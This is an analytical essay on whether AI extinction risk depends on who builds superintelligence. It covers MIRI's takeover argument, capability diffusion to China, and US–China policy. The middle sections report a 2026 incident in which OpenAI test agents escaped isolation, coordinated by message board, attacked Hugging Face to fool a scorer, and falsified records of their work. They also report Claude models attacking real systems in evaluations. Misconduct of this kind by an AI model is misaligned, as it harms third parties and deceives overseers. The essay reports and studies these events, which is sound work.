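1. Developers are trying to build superintelligence, and they will eventually succeed unless somebody stops them.
2. A superintelligence would pursue goals persistently and find ways around obstacles.
3. No developer using anything like present methods can make sure that those goals are the intended ones.
4. With almost any other goals, the system would do better by taking control of resources and preventing people from interfering.
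5. It would win the resulting conflict.

MIRI's *The Problem* explains the second premise with the chess program Stockfish, which doesn't need feelings about chess to keep choosing moves that lead to a win, whatever its opponent does. An AI that carries out long projects in an unpredictable world would have to be similarly persistent. The fourth premise follows fairly easily, since a system can achieve very little while it is switched off, and more computers and energy help with nearly any project. For the fifth, Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review by a parent, instead compares human plans for containing a superintelligence to five-year-olds planning a cookie raid.

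The argument depends most on its third premise, because the others explain why a failure would be deadly but don't show that a careful builder would fail. If careful developers could choose a superintelligence's goals, the conclusion would apply only to careless developers, and who built the system would matter a great deal.

Yudkowsky and Soares support this premise by pointing out that developers grow AI systems more than they design them, and that nobody can determine a system's goals by examining its weights. Their main analogy is evolution, which favoured people who survived and had children but produced people who crave ice cream. Training might likewise produce goals that lead to good behaviour during training but very different behaviour afterwards. Tests may not reveal the problem, because a system may behave differently once it has a chance to seize power. MIRI compares this to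 watching somebody play a board game to judge whether they would abuse power.

MIRI also accuses AI companies of carelessness. In 2023, for example, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence, then disbanded it ten months later. Carelessness is a reason to look for a better holder, but it doesn't show that every holder would fail. To support that broader claim, MIRI argues that even a well-funded crash programme would probably fail, because too few people could tell a working solution from a fatal one. It thinks solving the problem could take several generations of researchers.

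Kraus (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that this premise is weaker than it first appears. Unlike evolution, AI development has engineers who can pause it, look at the results and change course. Developers might also use weaker AI systems to help make stronger ones safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that methods tested on weak systems may fail on the first one able to kill everyone. Kraus answers that they never make clear why there should be such a sharp break between the weak systems and the dangerous one. If AI improves more gradually, developers can learn from each generation before building the next.

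Other critics also accept much of the case for danger but reject the certainty. The Argument finds the case for the fifth premise convincing but is unsure whether developers could shape an AI's goals well enough. It also says the book hardly defends the second premise's assumption that nobody could build a superintelligence that only answers questions and has no long-term goals of its own. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* calls an AI takeover plausible but argues that Yudkowsky's case for a probability above 98% fails.

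How much the holder matters depends on how likely the system is to escape control. If any superintelligence has a 95% chance of escaping its builder's control, the builder's aims affect the outcome in only one case in twenty. If the chance is 10%, they affect it in nine cases out of ten. A 10% chance of extinction would be intolerable by almost any standard, so the risk would still be holder-independent on the threshold reading. But people would also have strong reasons to care whether a democracy or a dictatorship controlled the system in the other 90% of cases.

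Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction vary widely, and nobody has a reliable way to choose between them. MIRI's research leaders put the chance above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has suggested 10% over 20 years as a reasonable figure to give governments, though he has also said his own estimate is above 50%.

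Governments may act on different odds from MIRI's. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call AI development "a race to suicide" and say no government would join it if it understood the danger. They concede that a reckless state might take the gamble if it expected a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think those odds are badly wrong. A government that believed those odds could still start a race, and its rivals might then follow out of fear.

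### The attack on Hugging Face

Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so the evidence about control comes from weaker systems. The most serious publicly documented failure happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing its models' hacking skills by giving practice tasks to tens of thousands of *agents*, copies of a model that work on a task by themselves. It meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Without being told to, about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models and data.

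OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, trace the attack to tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. The creators of the test estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets had this fault. Agents with such tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. They soon worked out how to produce the answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check their methods too, though OpenAI had apparently never set up such a check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool that scorer.

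More than 90% of the agents using the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task and unethical. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done, though all the cases the investigators found were small tests.

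About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. The investigators had agreed with OpenAI not to examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them.

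The incident supports the third premise, since OpenAI's training and instructions did not produce the behaviour OpenAI wanted. It also resembles a small version of the fourth, because agents that needed only a passing score sought access to other people's computers. It is much weaker evidence that a future system would want to kill anyone, or that developers cannot correct the fault. The agents were cheating on a test, and the attack wound down after many of their runs ended.

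People close to the subject still took the attack as a serious warning. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, felt it was more than halfway to a full AI takeover compared with the known cases of six months earlier, in which single agents typically altered a test or looked up the answers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. He also warned against dismissing the attack as one company's failure.

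His own company, Anthropic, had by then found milder incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, in six of which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the connection open. The oldest of the three models involved continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but wrongly concluded that it was not. The newest stopped once it had evidence that the target was real.

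Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of *alignment*, the work of making an AI's goals match its developer's intentions. It later reported two alignment problems as well: the models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. METR has documented dozens more cases of agents violating their developers' or users' intentions, across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

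### What an American incident shows about nationality

The attack disproves the claim that an American developer can always keep control of its systems. It cannot show that nationality makes no difference, because that would require comparing American developers with others. Even if there were no published cases from China, the reason would be unclear. Chinese developers might be more careful, have less capable agents, run fewer tests or keep their failures quiet. Companies that search for incidents and publish them will look worse than companies that do neither. Anthropic found its incidents only by searching old records, and the two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

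Incident counts are a poor way to compare even two American companies. Anthropic's six runs amount to about one in 23,500, whereas 700 of OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents joined the attack. But the tests were different, and OpenAI's agents could pass a discovery on to hundreds of others. Nearly all of the 700 were copies of one model, so together they are closer to one failure than to 700.

The causes are more informative than the count. Faulty tasks, training that rewards success and a way for agents to communicate are not specific to American developers. A Chinese developer that trained and tested equally capable agents in the same way could expect similar problems. This is a reason to doubt that a developer's nationality protects anyone, although developers in some countries may be more likely to make these mistakes.

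The developer's nationality was also a poor guide to which model was useful after the attack. Hugging Face's security team first asked Claude models to analyse the records of the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The team then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own computers, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. This doesn't show that GLM is safer, since a model that helps a defender with such material may also help an attacker.

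### The reply from developers' care

MIRI's argument conflicts with Amodei's claim of November 2026 that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". He stresses careful training, the developer's ability to see what is happening inside a model, and a readiness to hold back unsafe models. He also expects well-built AI to help defend against AI that others build carelessly. He believes safe development is possible and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

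The Hugging Face attack gives this reply some support. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. Agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. A developer that acted on those signs might have prevented the attack. Anthropic's newest model behaved better than its older ones, which suggests that alignment work may help. However, Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents.

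MIRI could accept all this and keep its conclusion. Better monitoring may prevent an attack by today's agents, but that wouldn't show that anyone could control a superintelligence. MIRI also points out that a developer can discover that a system is dangerous without learning how to make it safe. A cautious company can stop at that point, but a less cautious one may carry on. So even on MIRI's view, it matters who the holder is before the system exists, because some holders might decide not to build it.

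If Amodei is right about the causes, it makes sense to judge developers by their safety practices rather than their country. Training methods, monitoring and willingness to delay a release vary between companies under the same government. Suppose that American developers' chances of losing control of a powerful system range from 5% to 25%, and Chinese developers' chances from 10% to 30%. The Chinese average is worse, but approving every American developer and no Chinese one would mean accepting a company with a 25% chance of losing control and rejecting one with a 10% chance.

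People who think Chinese practice is weaker can reply that outsiders rarely know a developer's true figure, and that if outsiders know only where it is based, the national average is their best guide. These people also doubt that a developer's practice is separate from its country. Amodei himself goes on to mention "the societies that govern it" in the same sentence. A careful Chinese company might have to obey a government that wanted faster results, and employees, journalists and foreign investigators might be unable to reveal the problem.

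This is a serious objection, but it concerns particular features of a country, which people can also look for in the United States. OpenAI let outside investigators in and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but it also set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material from their report. An American developer that refused all such access would deserve less trust on this point than a Chinese one that allowed it.

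Some people favour an American lead on safety grounds too. *The Free World Must Prevail*, in Situational Awareness, argues that every month of lead matters for safety because the risks are greatest in a tight race. A developer that is well ahead has time to stop and investigate a warning, but the lead doesn't make anyone safer if the developer ignores the warning, as OpenAI did while American companies were ahead. MIRI thinks a lead of a few months would be far too short for a problem that could take generations to solve.

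## How AI capabilities pass from one holder to others

The first holder of an advanced AI capability may not be the only one for long, though arguments about who should control AI often assume it will be. A developer that refuses to help hackers delays them only briefly if a rival soon publishes a model that will help, and a democratic lead over China is useful only while it lasts. If a capability reaches other holders within months, knowing who had it first helps us judge the danger during those months, but not most of the danger afterwards.

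New holders may get different things. A copy of the weights is permanent, an account lasts only until the developer closes it, and smuggled chips contain no AI, though a developer can train a model on them.

### Published and stolen weights

Publishing a model's weights is the fastest way to spread it, and any refusals trained into it offer little protection afterwards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes tests in which the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few hacking tasks, but testers repeated the requests until it complied. One long attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Open weights also let a hospital, for example, run a model without sending patients'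 records to anyone else.

Stealing weights has much the same result, except that the thief may keep the copy secret and the developer may not notice the theft. Two well-known leaks apparently came through people who were allowed to have the files. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on an internet forum. In early 2024 an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models.

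A model's size gives some protection against theft. A model as large as Kimi K3 fills about 2.8 terabytes, which would take about six hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the copy takes about 26 days, which leaves more time to notice it. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025, though they don't stop an insider from carrying the model out on a disk.

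### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation trains a new model on an existing model's answers, so it does not require the existing model's weights file or an insider's help. The new model's developer asks questions that exercise the skills it wants, such as fixing software, and trains on only the good answers, including the intermediate steps when they are visible. This saves much of the cost of hiring experts to write examples. The new model learns most about whatever the questions covered, so it may copy the original well in some subjects and poorly in others.

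In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June 2026, Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic said this was the largest case it knew of. In February it had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts.

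The Alibaba figures come to about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day. A programmer who relies on Claude could easily send that many, so such an account doesn't look suspicious by itself. Anthropic would have had to link thousands of accounts to catch the operation.

Anthropic wanted something from the senators, since the same letter asked Congress to penalise distillation and to close loopholes in the chip controls. Alibaba had no comment, according to Eastland, in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much Alibaba's models gained from them. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* relays a further claim, that the campaign aimed to give Qwen the advanced capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had released that model only to selected partners, so the accounts presumably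 reached weaker versions of Claude. (Music publishers are meanwhile suing Anthropic for copying song lyrics to train Claude, which Anthropic defends as fair use.)

### Accounts and chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use American models openly. The Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, cites a Financial Times report from the summer of 2026 that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent in Singapore. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese army, but that list mainly governs what the Pentagon and its suppliers may buy. The sales were legal because export law did not stop a restricted parent company from getting AI services through an unrestricted subsidiary.

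Each developer sets its own rules on who can use its models and how. Google allows customers in Singapore and Hong Kong to use its models but forbids distillation. OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it thinks it can enforce its terms, and in June it suspended API users linked to Alibaba because it suspected distillation. Anthropic restricts access in China and Hong Kong, and has also reportedly acted against distillation through Singapore subsidiaries. A subsidiary loses access to the model when its account is closed, but its engineers can do a great deal of work with the model before then and save the answers.

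Companies can also use restricted chips without importing them. Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres on chips that the United States will not let them import, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter controls. The paper explains that American law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use.

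Other chips enter China illegally. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 660,000 *H100-equivalents* had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is a unit of compute equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, and the central figure is about a third of China's compute. The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the publicly alleged cases, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then reduces the total for false or exaggerated allegations and increases it for undetected smuggling, assuming that roughly a quarter comes to light. This gives a central estimate of about 530,000. The second multiplies the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gives about 700,000.

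The detection rate is the least certain part of the estimate. Epoch AI based it partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and smugglers may be better or worse at hiding. The amount that reached China is uncertain even in alleged cases. Federal prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, but the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth as reaching China. Customs records offer a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit networks, found diverted chips in six months of government records and thinks the true volume is almost certainly higher. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are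 being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes shipments to Russia as well.

### Independent discovery and falling costs

Even perfect security would not keep a capability with one holder, because other developers can develop it independently. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing. Both companies probably had enough compute and similar methods, since they are unlikely to have copied each other in so short a time. A third company with the same resources would probably have reached the same ability before long.

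Developers with less money can reach a given level of AI performance later, once the price has fallen. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with a simple model. A developer spends *i* dollars on training, which buys an amount of computation *f*ₕ(*i*) that depends on the price of hardware. Training methods turn that computation into a model with performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *f*ₐ depends on the quality of the methods. Over time, hardware gets cheaper and training methods improve, which has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given sum buys better performance, so the richest developers can reach levels no one has reached before.

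Figures from Pilz and colleagues can be used to estimate how fast the cost of reaching a given AI capability falls. The computation available per dollar doubled about every two years, and better methods halved the computation needed for a standard image-recognition task about every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost by about 72% a year. Actual prices fell at a similar rate. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 73% a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 68% a year. These figures are old, and costs at today's frontier may be falling faster or more slowly.

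Suppose, then, that a new capability costs $1 billion to train and that the cost falls by 70% a year.

| Years after the first model | Cost of the same capability | What $1 billion buys, at the original prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion of training |
| 1 | $300 million | $3.3 billion |
| 2 | $90 million | $11 billion |
| 3 | $27 million | $37 billion |
| 4 | $8.1 million | $123 billion |

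A developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget, $10 million, can afford the capability when 0.3ᵗ = 0.01, which is after about 3.8 years. With a tenth of the budget, it takes 1.9 years. If the cost fell by only half each year, the developer with $10 million would need 6.6 years. By the time that developer can afford the capability, the leader's $1 billion buys training that would originally have cost $100 billion, so the leader can still buy 100 times as much training. The gap may be even wider, because leaders also spend more each year. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, estimate that the cost of the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year.

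Which effect matters more depends on the danger. Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs a model with a certain level of ability. Richer developers' better models protect the victims only if they can produce a defence, and Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker. In a contest between two armies, the result may depend more on the difference between their models, so a leader can keep its advantage while the other side improves. That advantage shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Software for reading handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so even a developer with a billion dollars could hardly do better today.

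In the example, each developer trains its own model from scratch. But a developer can reach the same capability sooner by distilling someone else's model, and a person who only wants to use the capability needs no training budget once somebody publishes the weights.

### Measurements of the lag

Actual followers catch up much sooner than the developer with $10 million in the example. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch AI measured how long ago the best American score was last no higher than that day's best Chinese score, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. The longest was for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. The data end in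 December 2025.

A separate analysis by Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by four months between January and May 2026. This analysis used a more lenient test than the earlier one, so the shorter lag does not show that the Chinese had almost halved theirs, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models in the earlier data were open-weight. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless the older leader was better by a statistically significant margin. When Epoch AI required a higher score, the lag rose to six months. Both figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which suggests that their developers train them with the public tests in mind, and because the leading American companies do not release all their best models.

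Hacking is the most closely studied capability. UK AISI found a lag of four to seven months for the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks that require a model to carry out a long plan, and UK AISI treats it as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these simulations. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model, released in June, as about equal on hacking to an American model from February, and overall to one from December.

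Capabilities may also spread through models small enough to run on a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that could run on a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 with earlier frontier models on four benchmarks. The smaller models lagged by six to 12 months, and probably by longer in ordinary use, since developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks. Monitoring data centres cannot prevent this kind of use, though one card can do only a little work at a time.

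Some measurements compare scores instead of dates and make China look closer. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June 2026, down from 9% in May. Gaps like these are hard to interpret when both models are near the top of a scale. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly is only five points behind one that answers 95%, but makes twice as many mistakes.

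### From Claude Mythos Preview to Kimi K3

The events of 2026 test how long a developer can keep a dangerous capability to itself. Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find software flaws without help and combine them into attacks, so it mattered a good deal who had it. In April, Anthropic gave access to selected partners, who could use it to repair their own software. According to Anthropic, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025.

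Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The Wire China reported that within a day K3 had replaced Claude Fable 5 at the top of a well-known ranking of how well models code websites, the first Chinese model to do so. It looked as if a Chinese developer had caught up within three months and was about to give its model away.

The British and American institutes tested K3 together and published their findings a week later in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, ExploitBench, models try to turn each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, with credit for partial progress. K3 never reached the most serious stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best American models reached it for 20 of the 41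 flaws on average.

The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models finished in six and seven. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it a way in.

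How close K3 came to the best American models therefore depends on the capability. It was well short of them at building new attacks, but it could carry out a complete attack on an easy target, which previously only closed models could do. The tests also have limits. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models than the scores suggest. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the attacker faced no penalty for setting off an alarm.

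People also disagree about how Moonshot did it. Many suspected distillation, and in July the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 did so much worse at hacking. If American models refused most requests for attack code, a model trained on their answers would have had few examples to learn from. Neither the suspicion nor the test scores prove that Moonshot used distillation.

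By October, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking, and Epoch AI estimated that it was six to seven months behind the closed models. That puts it level with the closed models of March or April, but the estimate is too coarse to show whether it had matched Mythos Preview's jump in hacking ability.

Wider access had not yet visibly increased harm to the public. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults in June and September and detected no increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. A survey of individuals would miss most attacks on companies, and two months is not long for criminals to adopt K3. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the AI-run attacks known so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software.

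### What slows the spread

China's shortage of chips is the best evidence that capabilities don't spread automatically. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Its chips are also harder to use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for some years, although they can train on Chinese ones at extra cost.

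The gap in computing power between China and the United States is visible in their data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. By Epoch AI's central estimate, the chips smuggled into China have eight times the computing power of the Huawei site. Legal sales could add even more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically before 2028 or 2029.

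Despite this shortage, Chinese developers stayed within about seven months of the Americans on average. Anthropic attributes this to their talent and to smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation, and argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing those routes. That would be a large change, since the lag has never exceeded 14 months in Epoch AI's data. Closing several routes at once could plausibly lengthen the lag, because distillation also requires compute. But a developer that loses one route can use another, and better methods would continue to make training cheaper.

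Compute also limits how many copies of a model a follower can run, so a follower whose models are only a few months behind the leader's can still have far less power.

Some Chinese developers are also becoming less willing to publish their models. Alibaba keeps its newest large model behind an API, and Anthropic sees a wider shift toward closed models. Xi Jinping urged his audience at a Shanghai conference in July to encourage open source, but China has also proposed controls that may restrict what its developers can release. If the best Chinese models stay closed, criminals and smaller states will wait longer for new capabilities, but the Chinese government won't, because it has power over the developers. Keeping the models closed would therefore reduce the risk that comes from the number of holders, but would do little for people who mainly fear the Chinese state.

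Most states cannot build a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries, the United States and China, control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, and that the cost of competing rises every year. Other countries depend on the producers' permission to use these systems, as they learned in June 2026, when an American order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski advise them to keep open-weight models running on their own machines as a partial substitute. This can give a state roughly the capabilities that frontier models had several months earlier, as long as Chinese developers keep publishing open-weight models.

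## The case that China is the main danger

Chinese developers trail American ones by months, and many people in Washington regard the prospect of their catching up as the chief danger of AI. In clips from Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the United States wants to keep its lead, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says it "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". In April 2025 a committee of the House of Representatives called the Chinese company DeepSeek a profound threat to national security. Politicians might say much the same about any strong rival. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, make a fuller argument, which concerns what kind of government China has:

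1. China is the only country besides the United States with developers near the frontier.
2. Its government already uses AI for repression at home and for hacking abroad.
3. It faces no courts, elections or free press that could stop it from going further.
4. Its developers have weaker safeguards than American ones.
5. If it led in AI, it would set the rules for other countries.

The claim that China is the main danger is a comparison, so its premises have to be more true of China than of others who control advanced AI. Buying AI, for instance, doesn't make one army more alarming than another that buys the same thing.

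### Two scenarios and a ranking

*2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, describes two possible futures. In the first, the United States has made it hard for Chinese developers to smuggle chips, rent them abroad or distil American models, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for an advance that American developers make in 2028, and democracies use the time to repair their software and agree on rules. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, but China puts them to use faster. Its military hackers get into important infrastructure in most countries, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres and models to much of the developing world. The paper has no scenario in which a large American lead provokes China, or in which the American government abuses its lead.

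In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks the actors who might use AI to seize or keep power, based on their access to AI, existing political power and history of repression. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first because no other actor combines all three to the same degree. Democracies with advanced AI come second. They normally have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own citizens, but AI needs so few operators that a government might get around these safeguards, which Amodei thinks are already eroding in some democracies. He puts other non-democratic countries with large data centres third and AI companies fourth, and admits that the last is awkward for him to say as the head of one.

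Amodei's ranking of who poses the most danger depends on both repression and AI capability. North Korea, which he considers more repressive than China, has no significant AI industry. The United States has better models than China, but it has more checks on its government. He worries especially about who will be ahead when AI systems can design their own successors, because the leader's advantage might then become permanent.

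### The only rival near the frontier

This premise is well supported, since no third country has a developer competing for the lead. The American government's CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 and put it about eight months behind the best American models.

Chinese developers could stay close behind American ones without overtaking them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. They distil American models, copy methods American companies have already proved and buy similar training data more cheaply. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow anyone. A developer that caught up would lose most of these benefits, so the last few months of the gap may be the hardest to close.

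### Xinjiang

The strongest evidence about the Chinese government's intentions comes from Xinjiang, a region in the north-west with nearly 12 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. Police there use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits and flags people for officers to investigate. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the app that officers use with it and found that it marked people as suspicious if they used too much electricity, avoided their neighbours or stopped using a smartphone. According to a police bulletin leaked the same year, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to detention camps and formally arrested or detained another 706.

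In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's treatment of the Uyghurs might amount to crimes against humanity. The Chinese government rejects this. It describes the camps as vocational centres for preventing terrorism, and says that everyone in them had completed their training by the end of 2019.

Xinjiang is better evidence of what the Chinese government is willing to do than of what AI contributed. Anthropic cites it as a case of repression on a scale that people alone could not achieve, which is only partly right. Checkpoints there used facial recognition, but many of the surveillance app's rules were simple enough for a spreadsheet, and the government needed very large numbers of police and officials to collect the information and detain people.

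### The army and the hackers

According to Anthropic, the Chinese army is buying commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support hacking. Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had seen a dozen tenders from that year in which Chinese military bodies asked for products using DeepSeek. A tender shows only that the military wants a product, and Reuters could not establish whether suppliers had built all of them. The purchases are also weak evidence that China is more dangerous than other countries, since the American military buys AI from American developers, including Anthropic.

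Hacking is better evidence of a threat to other countries. In February 2024 American agencies warned that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had hidden in the networks of American power, water and transport companies, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it. The group did not need AI for this, but the campaign Anthropic detected in 2025, in which Claude carried out most of the operation, suggests that Chinese hackers will use AI when they can. The United States hacks as well. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers.

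Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese Communist Party would have been the first to use its ability to find software flaws. Chinese law makes this plausible, because since 2021 it has required technology companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use, but American companies have no comparable general duty to report the flaws they find to the government.

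### Whether repression at home threatens anyone else

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a country's authoritarianism is internal and does not make it a threat to others. It cites Amodei's own remark that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the Party's AI.

A government that represses its own people won't necessarily attack other countries. Autocracies such as Oman have lived peacefully with their neighbours, and democracies have invaded distant countries. But those who fear China can instead point to its conduct abroad. Besides the hacking, China has refused to rule out force against Taiwan, and its companies export surveillance systems. They can also argue that harm to China's 1.4 billion people matters even if it never spreads beyond the country.

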